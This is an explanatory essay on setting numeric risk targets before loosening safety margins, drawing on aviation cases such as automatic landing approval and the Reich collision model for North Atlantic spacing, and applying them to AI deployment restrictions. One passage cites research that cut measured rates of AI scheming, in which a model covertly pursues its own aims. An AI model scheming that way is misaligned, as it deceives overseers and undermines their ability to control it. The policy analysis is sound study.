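# Setting numeric risk targets before loosening restrictions on AI systems: the aviation precedent and its limits

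## Safety margins, acceptable risk and the parts of a numeric safety case

Many safety rules require a margin, meaning more distance, more checking or tighter limits on action than a system needs when everything goes well. Margins cost money and reduce capacity, so eventually someone proposes to shrink one. The people in charge can test a smaller margin by trying it for a while and counting accidents, but only if the accidents that the margin prevents are common. If they are very rare, years can pass without one even when the smaller margin is unsafe.

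Aviation authorities faced this problem in the 1960s, when they considered letting aircraft fly closer together across the North Atlantic. They first set a target level of safety (target for short), which is the highest rate of a stated kind of accident that decision makers will accept, per unit of exposure such as a flight hour. They then built a mathematical model to estimate the collision rate at the proposed spacing, collected data on how accurately aircraft navigated, and compared the estimate with the target before changing anything.

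AI developers and regulators now face similar decisions. They have restricted AI systems partly as a precaution, the restrictions are expensive, and there is pressure to loosen them. It is an open question whether aviation's method can guide those decisions.

### What a separation minimum costs

A separation minimum is the smallest sideways, lengthwise or vertical distance that air traffic control may plan between two aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, points out in *Project 30/10* (2024) that these minima determine how efficient the whole system can be, and that controllers should not delay traffic with excessive ones.

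The cost of a separation minimum is clearest when it shrinks. US controllers used to keep aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet. Halving that distance opened six more flight levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, so more aircraft could cruise near the altitude where they burn least fuel. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) web page *Domestic Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (DRVSM)* gives an estimated fuel saving of $393 million in the first year and $5.3 billion over ten years, with benefits six times the costs. Reducing lengthwise spacing has had a similar benefit. In *New separation standard permanently adopted over the North Atlantic*, the British air traffic service NATS reports that satellite surveillance let controllers cut this spacing from 40 nautical miles (nm) to 14, so more aircraft could share the fastest routes.

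Reducing the minimum separation between aircraft is not always worthwhile. In *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998), the FAA and the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol warned that closer spacing at cruising height might only move congestion to the airports. Controllers also tend to keep aircraft further apart than the rules require, and their workload can limit traffic before the spacing does. The paper therefore recommended checking for a real economic benefit before modelling the risk.

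The same paper describes where some margins came from. Around 1950, the users of Washington National Airport agreed on three miles between aircraft under radar control. The US military had already chosen three miles, mainly to stop the blips of two aircraft from merging on the screen. By one account, the civilian figure was a compromise between controllers, who wanted less, and pilots, who wanted more. An unpublished FAA staff study of the early 1970s found that "no rationale exists" for the radar minima then in use. A margin chosen this way may be far too large or slightly too small, and knowing its origin doesn't help anyone work out how much they could safely reduce it.

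### Deployment restrictions as margins

The nearest equivalent in AI is a deployment restriction, meaning any limit on a system's use that serves as a safety margin. These restrictions take quite different forms.

- **A human supervisor.** A safety driver sits in a self-driving car, ready to take the wheel. In breast screening, a second radiologist reads each mammogram.
- **Staged or vetted access.** A developer releases a model to a small group first, or gives its riskier abilities only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.
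- **Blocked topics.** The developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, or adds filters that stop them, for instance on growing dangerous pathogens.
- **Approval of actions.** An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has to wait for a person's consent before it spends money or deletes files.
- **Limits on training.** A developer pauses a training run, caps it, or cuts the model off from the internet while the run lasts.

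Each of these restrictions has a drawback that people notice. The safety driver and the second radiologist have to be paid, and radiologists are scarce. A filter on pathogen information also blocks people who work on vaccines. An agent that stops for approval every few minutes saves its user little time.

### How to read very small rates

Aviation risk targets are written in powers of ten, so a rate of 10⁻⁸ is ten times as high as a rate of 10⁻⁹. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour means five expected accidents in every billion hours of flight, or one in every 200 million. At that rate, someone who flies 1,000 hours in a lifetime would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being aboard for a fatal accident.

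"Expected" refers to a long-run average. It is no timetable: a system with one expected collision per century can have one next week.

A rate also needs a unit of exposure, such as the flight hour, and the choice of unit changes how large the same risk appears. FAA and Eurocontrol illustrated this by applying an assumed rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour to 1995 traffic in three regions, counting one collision as two accidents.

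| Region | Flight hours per year | Chance of a collision per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasman Sea | 30,600 | 1 in 4,357 |
| North Atlantic | 835,500 | 1 in 160 |
| Europe | 5,778,000 | 1 in 23 |

An hour of flying is equally safe for a passenger in all three regions, but collisions would happen far more often in Europe. Forecasts at the time implied that traffic growth would raise Europe's yearly chance of a collision to 1 in 19 by 2000, even if the risk per hour stayed the same. If the authorities instead held every region to the same yearly chance, people flying over the Tasman Sea would bear about 189 times the hourly risk of people flying over Europe. The paper therefore preferred to measure fatal accidents per flight hour, but advised considering the yearly figure too, since that is what the public sees.

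The unit for measuring AI risk is sometimes obvious, such as a mile driven or a patient screened, but it is much less obvious for a model that might help someone build a weapon. One could count risk per question, per user or per year. Because AI use is growing quickly, a constant risk per question could mean a steeply rising risk per year.

Target rates are also too small for operating experience alone to show whether a system meets them. For the North Atlantic, the planning group of the states and airlines concerned had chosen a target of 0.2 accidents per ten million flight hours (2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour). The FAA's *Considerations on Collision Risk Analysis for Decision Making in the NAT Region* (1981) equates this to about one collision in 150 years. It estimates that the system would need over 160 million flight hours without an accident, more than 400 years of traffic, before the record alone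 could give even 50% confidence that the system met the target.

A bare zero-failure calculation gives a smaller number. The chance of seeing no collisions in T hours is e^(−rT), where r is the collision rate per hour, and it falls to one half when T reaches 0.69/r. If r is 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour, half the accident rate, T is 69 million hours. That is still a century or more of traffic, and it gives only 50% confidence. A decision could therefore double the risk of collision without anyone seeing the difference in their working life.

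### The six parts of the North Atlantic procedure

The way round this is to estimate the rare event from common ones. Aircraft hardly ever collide over the ocean, but they stray from their tracks often enough to measure. The FAA paper set out the procedure as six linked parts:

1. The **target** states how much collision risk is acceptable.
2. The **collision risk model** is a formula that turns measurable quantities, such as navigation errors and traffic density, into an estimated collision rate.
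3. The **performance specification** sets limits on navigation errors, chosen so that traffic within those limits has an estimated collision rate below the target.
4. **Monitoring** uses radar to measure how far off track real aircraft are when they come back within range of land.
5. **Certification** requires each type of aircraft and navigation system to show adequate accuracy before it may use the airspace.
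6. The **decision rule** lays down what evidence is enough to approve or reject a change, and how large a chance of a wrong answer the authorities will run.

The paper's main argument was that nobody can change one part of a numeric safety case in isolation. If analysts switch to a less cautious model, the estimated risk drops even though every aircraft flies exactly as before. If the target stays the same, the authorities may then approve a spacing they would earlier have thought too dangerous. The FAA had in mind an ongoing dispute that accompanied the October 1980 reduction in spacing from 120 to 60 nm.

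It also acknowledged the limits of the mathematics. Estimated risk is unlikely to equal real risk and at best rises and falls with it, so the assumptions should be cautious. Choosing the target is a social and political decision. Collision risk would be zero only if one aircraft at a time were allowed onto the route system, and any other arrangement trades some safety for cheaper and more available flights.

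In several industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The North Atlantic procedure produces a numeric one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), stresses that regulators, users and developers have to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate, meaning the risk left once safeguards are in place. Its example is a training method from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research that cut the measured rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Without a target, nobody can judge whether that rate is low enough.

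Some industries set two risk thresholds instead of one. A risk above the upper threshold is intolerable whatever the benefits, and a risk below the lower one needs only monitoring. Operators have to make any risk in between "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

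### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold, such as the aviation target, is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, a limit on how many percentage points a given system may add to the likelihood of criminals causing a stated amount of economic damage.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of numeric risk targets. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers set safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. These thresholds are attractive because developers can test for an ability far more easily than they can estimate a probability of harm. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,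 Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when they are not tied to concrete accidents.

In aviation terms, a capability threshold looks like a performance specification that no one has derived from a risk target. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found roughly this problem in Microsoft's policy. Microsoft commits to reducing risk to "an acceptable level", but the policy has no risk modelling to show that its thresholds and safeguards do so. Whether AI companies should adopt risk thresholds is debated, mainly because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

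### Absolute targets and marginal risk

Aviation uses an absolute target, which limits the total rate of a kind of accident. Much of the discussion about AI instead concerns marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this sensible in general, since a difference is easier to measure than a total. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to models whose weights anyone may download. Such a model adds little risk if it only does what cheap and accessible tools already do, and the framework would allow models well below the frontier to be released with lighter checks.

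An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, which could be human performance, the world as it was in 2023, the developer's previous model or a rival's current one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a rise in total risk. If each new model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, and everyone accepts 5% as small, ten releases raise the risk by 63%.

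Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if another company released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues note that an airline could not reasonably ask its regulator for looser rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also doubt that a company can verify a rival's safeguards well enough to apply such a clause. Some harms, they add, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second lax model adds to the harm even if one already exists.

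A figure for marginal risk can still serve as a numeric limit if its baseline stays fixed and it gives the added harm as an absolute amount rather than a percentage. Koessler and colleagues insist on the second condition because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

### The cases

Four aviation decisions show how the method works. British regulators set the first numeric target in the late 1950s, when they had to judge automatic landing systems. The next two decisions applied the same basic model to aircraft spacing over the North Atlantic. Planners refused to reduce the spacing to 90 nm in the 1960s, but it was reduced to 60 nm in 1980. The fourth decision, to halve vertical separation, adds the problem of mistakes by crews and controllers, which a model of instrument errors leaves out.

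The AI cases range from harms people can count to harms they can only estimate. Missed cancers and car crashes are frequent enough to study with trials and statistics, and the proposals for breast screening and driverless cars would both remove a human check. Catastrophic misuse of a frontier model has almost no record, so two further cases cover possible substitutes for that record, which are proposed numeric limits on risk and quantitative models that try to estimate it. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to resume training and to release its Astra model are included because a developer had to weigh the evidence and choose without an agreed target to measure it against.

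## Automatic landing in Britain and where the first target came from

In the late 1950s the Air Registration Board, which certified British airliners, had to decide whether to approve a system that would land passenger aircraft automatically in bad weather. Pilots of the French Aéropostale had landed blind for years, but no country had approved the practice for airliners. *The Safety and Reliability of Complex Systems*, a paper Lloyd wrote from within the Board, distinguishes two kinds of airworthiness rule. Engineers base one kind on past experience. For the other, they choose a level of safety and work out the highest probability they can allow for each failure. Because there was little experience of automatic landing, the Board chose a level of safety.

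According to the FAA and Eurocontrol, the Board studied nearly twenty airline landing accidents, mostly of propeller aircraft, and found a rate of about one accident per million landings. It then required the automatic system to have a predicted failure rate of no more than one in ten million landings. It also assumed that every failure would cause a fatal accident, which was pessimistic, since a pilot can sometimes take over.

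Twenty accidents are enough to estimate a rough rate. Allowing for chance, the true figure was probably between 0.6 and 1.5 per million. The factor of ten affected the target much more than this uncertainty did. It came from the principle that the new system should improve on the record and must not worsen it. Even if automatic landing had prevented none of the existing accidents, a system that met the requirement would have added at most a tenth to the total.

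### What the analysis could and could not prove

The Board wanted manufacturers to demonstrate the failure rate as far as possible, but nobody could do this by test flights alone. Showing a rate below one in ten million with 95% confidence takes about 30 million landings without a failure, more than the Board's whole accident record covered, so designers had to calculate the rate from the failure rates of components.

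The British Trident airliner, for instance, had three parallel control channels. Suppose that the system fails only if two channels fail during the same landing, and that each channel fails independently with probability p. The chance of a system failure is then about 3p², which stays within one in ten million if p is no higher than about 1 in 5,500. About 16,000 landings or simulated landings without a channel failure would demonstrate that.

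The weak point is the assumption that the channels fail independently. A shared power supply or a common design error could disable all three at once. If that happened once in a million landings, the system's failure rate would be ten times the target, however reliable each channel was.

The Board knew about this kind of weakness. According to FAA and Eurocontrol, it thought the analysis had little or no value as a guide to absolute safety, but was useful for comparing alternatives. Many errors cancel out in a comparison. If only one failure in five is fatal, the estimates for two rival designs are both five times too high, and the safer design still has the lower estimate. The errors don't cancel when an assumption favours one design. By treating every failure as fatal, the Board gave no credit to a simpler autopilot that switches itself off harmlessly and leaves the pilot to fly, an option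 engineers later adopted.

A numeric requirement also left designers free to choose their own solution. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that the conventional rules had begun to seem too constraining for such complex systems, so the authorities specified the level of safety and left the analysis to the designer. The Board was slow to turn its approach into formal regulations. As late as 1968, Mayes's *Autolanding and Safety* found the requirements for blind landing only in technical notes and working drafts, and attributed this to the Board's reluctance to devise arbitrary rules for so new an operation.

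### Three ways to derive a target

**Past accidents and an improvement factor.** The Board divided the historical rate by ten. A later draft method, Eurocontrol's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, starts from 129 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets between 1990 and 2002, sorts the relevant ones by type and phase of flight, and adjusts them for trends up to 2004. It then sets targets for 2015 low enough to keep the yearly number of accidents from rising as traffic grows. The improvement factor therefore comes from the traffic forecast. If traffic doubles, the accident rate per flight has to halve.

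For accidents to which air traffic management contributes, the method gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, somewhat higher than the European target already in force. Some of the individual targets are based on very little data. Only three aircraft in the set had been in fatal mid-air collisions, which is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from under one to nearly nine. None had been in a fatal taxiway collision. Because a target of zero would be useless, the method uses other estimates for gaps like this, such as an analysis of lesser incidents that can lead to accidents.

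A risk target can also be set by comparing an hour of flying with an hour of everyday life. In 1975 an ICAO panel used British death rates to put the risk for the healthiest age groups at six deaths per ten million person-hours. Flying was worse than this benchmark, with 10.5 fatal accidents per ten million flying hours from 1965 to 1973. A wider study by several countries, which also looked at factory work, railways and roads, suggested a target of one to six fatal accidents per ten million flying hours from all causes.

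The mortality figure, as FAA and Eurocontrol report it, looks too high. Six deaths per ten million hours is an annual risk of about 1 in 190, but well under 1 in 1,000 British teenagers died each year at the time. Either the panel defined its healthiest groups broadly or someone misplaced a power of ten. A benchmark based on teenagers would give a target roughly ten times as strict.

A regulator can also start from how many years the public should expect between accidents, as the FAA's *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk to Space Missions* (2024) does for rocket debris. The FAA wanted 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal aircraft accident in 80 years, an average lifetime. The zero-failure calculation used for the North Atlantic also works here. Setting e^(−80r) to 0.95 gives r = 0.0006412 accidents per year, or one per 1,560 years. The FAA allowed each exposed flight a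 risk of at most 1 in 10 million, so at most 0.0006412 / 10⁻⁷ = 6,412 flights could be exposed per year.

These methods give very different results for the same traffic. The table applies each one to the North Atlantic in 1995, when traffic was 835,500 flight hours a year.

| Method | Fatal accidents allowed per flight hour | Average years between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1973 accident rate, divided by ten | 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 |
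| Mortality of the healthiest age groups, as reported | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| 95% chance of no accident in 80 years | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,560 |

The highest limit is almost 800 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because the accident record and the mortality figure cover every cause of accident, while the FAA's 80-year criterion covers a single hazard. But if ten causes shared the limit of 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ equally, each would still get about 14 times what the 80-year criterion allows. The rest of the gap comes from whether risk is limited per hour or per year, since only a yearly limit becomes stricter for each flight as traffic grows.

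### Dividing the total among causes

A target for all accidents is of little use to someone who designs an altimeter or plans a route, because they need to know what share of the total their part of the system is allowed to contribute.

For aircraft systems, a common share of the total risk is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure that would destroy the aircraft. The mailing-list discussion *Difference between software reliability and astrology* quotes the explanation from E. Lloyd and W. Tye's book *Systematic Safety* (1982). If an aircraft type has as many as 100 possible catastrophic failures, each at 10⁻⁹, the total is 10⁻⁷. One participant had remembered the assumed number of failures as about ten, which would make the total 10⁻⁸. The requirement on each component is the same in both cases, but the implied safety of the whole aircraft differs by a factor of ten.

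Equal shares are simple, but they ignore how much it costs to reduce each risk. Dividing the total according to past accidents would give the most generous allowance to the kind of accident that had killed most often. In Eurocontrol's data, mid-air collisions account for 3 of the 129 fatal accidents, and flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 34. Out of a total of 10⁻⁷, mid-air collisions would get 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ and flights into the ground 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. ICAO's actual allowance for collisions en route is 5 × 10⁻⁹ for each of the three dimensions in which aircraft can lose separation, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in all, which is over six times the historical share.

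The boundaries between causes are also uncertain. Eurocontrol found it "surprisingly difficult" to define which accidents air traffic management causes directly, and it found gaps and inconsistencies in the existing targets. If an aircraft hits a hill because the crew misread a controller's unclear instruction, the accident could count against either the controller or the crew. Under radar control, planners would have to split the collision allowance again, between errors in the displayed position and mistakes by people. A larger share for radar error would justify closer spacing but leave a smaller share for human mistakes, which are much harder to measure.

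Separate risk allowances can also add up to more than anyone intended. The FAA's 80-year criterion applies to one hazard at a time. If twenty hazards each just meet it, the chance of going 80 years without a fatal accident from any of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

### Radar separation, set without a target

For decades, US controllers used distances that nobody had derived from an accident rate, including the three-mile radar minimum and a five-mile minimum for aircraft more than 40 miles from the radar. The five-mile minimum appeared in a 1953 manual, and FAA and Eurocontrol think it almost certainly reflected the wider arcs that distant aircraft make on the screen. An early two-mile spacing on final approach may have had more to do with runways than with radar. At the speed of a DC-3, the common airliner of the time, it put 72 seconds between arrivals, which gave each aircraft time to land and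 roll out before the next one arrived.

In the early 1970s, the FAA staff study that had found no rationale for these minima proposed one. It assumed the worst expected radar accuracy, drew a zone around each aircraft that would contain its true position 95% of the time, and added one nautical mile as "a type of safety valve". If the errors are independent, both aircraft are outside their zones 0.25% of the time. To turn that figure into a collision rate, an analyst would also need to know how far outside the zones the aircraft stray, how often pairs fly at the minimum distance, and how often a controller or pilot intervenes.

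The radar minima have a good safety record, so the people who set them by judgement didn't choose badly. But as of 1998, the arrival of transponders, which report an aircraft's identity and altitude to the radar, had not led to any reduction in domestic separation, because no formula linked radar accuracy to collision risk. Restrictions can also be loosened without a numeric target. From the 1970s the FAA used extensive demonstrations, tests and consultation to reduce the spacing required between parallel runways for independent instrument approaches, and by 1998 the requirement was down to 3,400 feet.

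### Who decides what is acceptable

The landing record gave the Air Registration Board no reason to divide by ten rather than by five or fifty. Nor does any calculation show that the healthiest age group is the right comparison, or that 80 years is long enough to wait for an accident. A critic can fairly object that a target is a social choice presented as engineering, and that expressing it in powers of ten discourages outsiders from arguing with it.

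The choice is harder to defend when one group takes the risk and another gets the benefit. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* says the FAA justified its first limits for commercial launches by comparing them with "normal background risk", the risks people accept voluntarily in daily life. Airline passengers get cheaper flights when aircraft fly closer together, but they gain much less from a rocket launch, and few know they are flying near one.

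The objection is correct about where targets come from, but a social choice is still made when there is no target. Whoever settled on three miles also accepted some rate of collision, without knowing what it was. A written number gives outsiders something to dispute and lets them see when an authority has become more tolerant of risk. This defence holds only if the authority keeps to its number or publicly explains any change.

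The FAA's rules on space debris are a recent test of that. Before each launch or re-entry, the agency closes an aircraft hazard area. According to its web page *Debris Response Areas*, this area is large enough to keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft outside it to one in a million. Air traffic control normally applies a stricter limit of 10⁻⁹ for a fatal accident from any one hazard. To reconcile the two standards, the 2024 order let flights use airspace near the closed area at up to 100 times the normal limit, provided that no more than 6,412 flights did so in any 12 months. The FAA stressed that these conditions had to be applied together.

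On 8 June 2026 the FAA's Executive Safety Council removed the cap on the number of flights. The change became news in October, when Head (2026) reported it in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*. The most hazardous airspace remains closed, so an individual flight through the outer zone is no more dangerous than before, but any number of flights may now go through it.

We can use the old figures to estimate what this could mean. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants as many as 10,000 launches a year of the company's Starship rocket by 2030. If each launch exposed ten flights to the maximum risk of 1 in 10 million, there would be 100,000 exposed flights a year and one expected fatal accident per century. The chance of having no fatal accident in 80 years would fall from 95% to 45%. This estimate is pessimistic, because most exposed flights would face less than the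 maximum risk, and SpaceX may never reach Musk's launch rate.

Debris can also endanger aircraft without hitting them. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) describes how a Starship explosion forced a jet with 283 passengers to change course. When the jet ran low on fuel, the pilot declared an emergency and flew through the debris zone to reach an airport. The 2024 limits cover only collisions with debris, so the FAA has to assess this kind of danger separately.

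## The refused reduction to 90 nautical miles and the Reich collision model

In 1964, aircraft tracks across the North Atlantic were 120 nautical miles apart. Radar did not cover most of the ocean, so nobody on the ground could see whether a crew was on the right track. Crews worked out their position from long-range radio signals, beacons, Doppler instruments and occasionally the stars. P. G. Reich, of the mathematics department at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, called the resulting deviations "flying errors". In *Analysis of Long-Range Air Traffic Systems*, Reich (1966) described the task as choosing separations large enough to absorb these errors, but not so large that they delay or divert traffic needlessly.

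Jets had nearly filled the airspace by then, and there was a proposal to reduce the spacing to 90 nautical miles. According to *An Aircraft Collision Model*, the argument over navigation standards set airline owners, who wanted lower costs, against pilots, who wanted more safety.

ARCON Corporation's *Systems Analysis of the North Atlantic Air Traffic Complex* (1962), a study for the FAA, estimated that halving the sideways spacing would add only about 40% to capacity under the existing procedures, while organising the traffic into a common set of routes each day could more than double capacity without new equipment. The study also warned that realistic estimates of collision risk would need better statistics on blunders, gathered from ordinary flights rather than controlled experiments.

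The authorities left the spacing at 120 nm because they weren't confident that 90 nm would be safe. In 1965 ICAO set up the North Atlantic Systems Planning Group to study the question and to work out how such decisions should be made.

### The target

The planning group derived its target from accident statistics. It first gave a range of 0.15 to 0.4 accidents per ten million flying hours (1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour) for collisions caused by sideways errors alone. It later chose a single value of 0.2 (2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour) because it expected better technology to allow a safer system. The group counted each collision as two accidents because it involves two aircraft, so a target of 0.2 allows one collision per 100 million flying hours.

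The British air traffic authorities adopted an accident rate of one in ten million in *An A.T.C. Survey of North Atlantic Navigation Problems* (1965). If they meant flying hours, that rate allowed five times as many accidents as the planning group's later value. Even so, they concluded that no separation could safely change immediately, and that navigation would have to improve before 90 nm was acceptable.

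### Why accident counts could not settle it

The accident record is almost useless for checking a target of one collision per 100 million hours, because the zero-failure calculation requires 69 million hours without a collision for just 50% confidence that the system meets it.

The FAA put the requirement at over 160 million hours, but its paper doesn't show the calculation. Allowing one collision in the record gives a similar figure. At a rate of r collisions per hour, the chance of at most one collision in T hours is (1 + rT)e^(−rT), which falls to one half at rT = 1.68, or 168 million hours when r = 10⁻⁸. The match may be a coincidence, because the paper describes a record with no accidents. Putting the accident rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ into the zero-failure formula would give only 35 million hours, but this would be a mistake because the two accidents in a collision always happen together and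 so aren't separate pieces of evidence.

Detecting that a change has made things worse takes even longer. To distinguish a collision rate from double that rate, with a 5% chance of being wrong in either direction, an analyst needs a period long enough to expect about 16 collisions at the lower rate. If the lower rate is one collision per 150 years, that period is about 2,400 years.

The obvious remedy is to count something more common. Pilots sometimes saw an aircraft that had strayed from the next track, and a rise in such reports might have revealed a rise in collision risk. At the Royal Aircraft Establishment, Robinson (1965), in *Assessment of Changes in Collision Risk of North Atlantic Air Traffic*, tested this idea and found that sightings were too rare, relative to collisions, to reveal even a severe change. A colleague looked at a more careful version, in which staff would check each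 report against air traffic control records. D. E. Lloyd (1967), in *Can Sighting Reports Indicate Collision Risk over the North Atlantic*, also concluded that there would be too few confirmed sightings to detect an important change in a reasonable time. (This is not the Lloyd of the Air Registration Board.)

That left the navigation errors themselves, which radar could measure on every flight. The remaining problem was how to estimate the chance of a collision from errors such as an aircraft being 20 nm off its track.

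### Deriving the Reich model

Reich published his solution in a series of reports in November 1964. It applies to aircraft on parallel tracks outside radar cover. The relevant case here is two aircraft at the same flight level on neighbouring tracks, separated only by their sideways spacing.

The Reich model treats every aircraft as a box with length L, width W (the wingspan) and height H. Two identical boxes overlap lengthwise when their centres are less than L apart in that direction. The same rule applies to width with W and to height with H. The aircraft collide when they overlap in all three directions at once.

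**Sideways overlap.** Let f(y) be the probability density of an aircraft's distance y from its assigned track. If the errors of the two aircraft are independent, the density for their being side by side, when the planned spacing is S, is

C(S) = ∫ f(y) f(y − S) dy

This adds up every way the two errors can close the gap, whether one aircraft strays the whole distance or each strays part of it. For the aircraft to overlap sideways, their centres must come within W of each other on either side, so the probability is Py ≈ 2W × C(S).

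Pz is the probability that two aircraft assigned to the same level overlap vertically. Accurate height-keeping increases Pz. If both aircraft hold their level perfectly, only their sideways spacing protects them.

**Lengthwise overlap** depends on traffic. Occupancy, E, is the average number of aircraft at the same level on neighbouring tracks within a distance D ahead of or behind a typical aircraft. If these neighbours are equally likely to be anywhere in that stretch, the average number that overlap lengthwise at a given moment is E × L/D. Occupancy changes with traffic, so analysts have to keep measuring it. For instance, *Study of Traffic Packing over the North Atlantic* (Sheil, 1977) updated an analysis of 1967 traffic with data for 1973.

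Multiplying the three results gives the fraction of time an aircraft overlaps a neighbour in all directions. The collision rate is the number of times such overlaps begin per hour, so it also depends on speed. If one aircraft passes another at relative speed u along the track, the lengthwise overlap lasts 2L/u hours. If aircraft spend a fraction p of their time overlapping lengthwise, new lengthwise overlaps begin p × u/(2L) times per hour. The same reasoning applies to the sideways relative speed v and the vertical relative speed w.

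A collision begins when two aircraft already overlap in two directions and start to overlap in the remaining one. There are three ways for this to happen, so the model adds three terms:

A = Py × Pz × (L/D) × [ Es × (u/2L + v/2W + w/2H) + Eo × (2V/2L + v/2W + w/2H) ]

Here Es is the occupancy for neighbours flying in the same direction and Eo the occupancy for those flying in the opposite direction. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each cruising at speed V, close at 2V, so 2V replaces u in the second bracket.

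A is the number of accidents per flying hour. It does not need to be doubled, because it counts the collisions that a typical aircraft suffers in an hour, so each collision is already counted once for each aircraft involved.

### A worked example

The FAA reports that, with the traffic and other values agreed for the later 60 nm spacing, the model meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ if C(60) is at most 6.45 × 10⁻⁶ per nm. The example below uses this published limit and the dimensions of a Boeing 747. Its traffic and speed values are round numbers chosen to be consistent with that limit.

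| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L, W, H | Length, wingspan and height | 0.038, 0.032 and 0.010 nm |
| C(60) | Density for two aircraft being side by side when planned 60 nm apart | 6.45 × 10⁻⁶ per nm |
| Pz | Probability of vertical overlap at the same level | 0.25 |
| D | Distance ahead or behind within which a neighbour counts | 120 nm |
| Es, Eo | Occupancy, same and opposite direction | 0.6 and 0 |
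| u, v, w | Relative speed along the track, sideways and vertically | 15, 50 and 1 knots |

The probability of sideways overlap is Py = 2 × 0.032 × 6.45 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about one moment in 2.4 million. The number of neighbours overlapping lengthwise is 0.6 × 0.038/120 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, which amounts to about 0.7 seconds in each hour of flight. The three speed terms are 197, 781 and 50 per hour, or 1,028 in total. The accident rate is therefore

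A = 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.25 × 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 1,028 = 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ per flying hour

About three quarters of this comes from the sideways term, in which a straying aircraft drifts into its neighbour from the side. For head-on traffic at a cruising speed of 480 knots, the first speed term rises from 197 to more than 12,600 per hour, so an oncoming neighbour adds about 13 times as much risk as one flying the same way.

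The same arithmetic shows why sightings were of little use. Suppose a crew could notice a stray aircraft within 5 nm sideways and lengthwise, whatever its exact height. With the values above, such encounters would happen about 500 times as often as collisions. At one collision per 150 years, that means three or four encounters a year across the whole ocean. If crews saw, reported and correctly identified one in ten of them, it would take about 45 years to notice that the risk had doubled.

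### Why the tails decide the result

Errors in most of the example's inputs have only a modest effect on the estimated accident rate. A vertical overlap probability that is 20% too low makes the estimate 20% too low. The exception is C(S), because it depends on how often aircraft make very large errors, which are the errors a sample is least likely to contain.

An analyst who measured a few hundred flights might summarise them by their standard deviation and assume a normal (bell-shaped) curve. For a standard deviation σ, this gives

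C(S) = e^(−S²/4σ²) / (2σ√π)

Another candidate is the double exponential, a curve with a sharp peak and much longer tails. Its density is f(y) = e^(−|y|/k)/(2k), its standard deviation is k√2, and it gives

C(S) = (k + S) e^(−S/k) / (4k²)

As the spacing S increases, the density falls much faster under the normal curve than under the double exponential, because the normal curve's exponent grows in magnitude with the square of S, while the double exponential's grows only in proportion to S.

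Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 10 nm. They look similar near the track, with 68% of errors within 10 nm under the normal curve and 76% under the double exponential. But an aircraft would be more than 45 nm off track, halfway across a 90 nm gap, about once in 147,000 observations under the normal curve and about once in 580 under the double exponential.

The planning group came to use a mixture of two double exponentials, one often taken to represent ordinary navigation and the other blunders, such as steering for the wrong point. The last column of the table below uses such a mixture and assumes that 1% of observations are blunders, with an average error of 25 nm. This raises the overall standard deviation only from 10 to 10.6 nm. All the rates use the FAA's ratio between C(S) and the accident rate, so they are illustrations, not a reconstruction of the planning group's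 results.

| Spacing | Normal curve | Double exponential | Double exponential with 1% blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 nm | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 8.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90 nm | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
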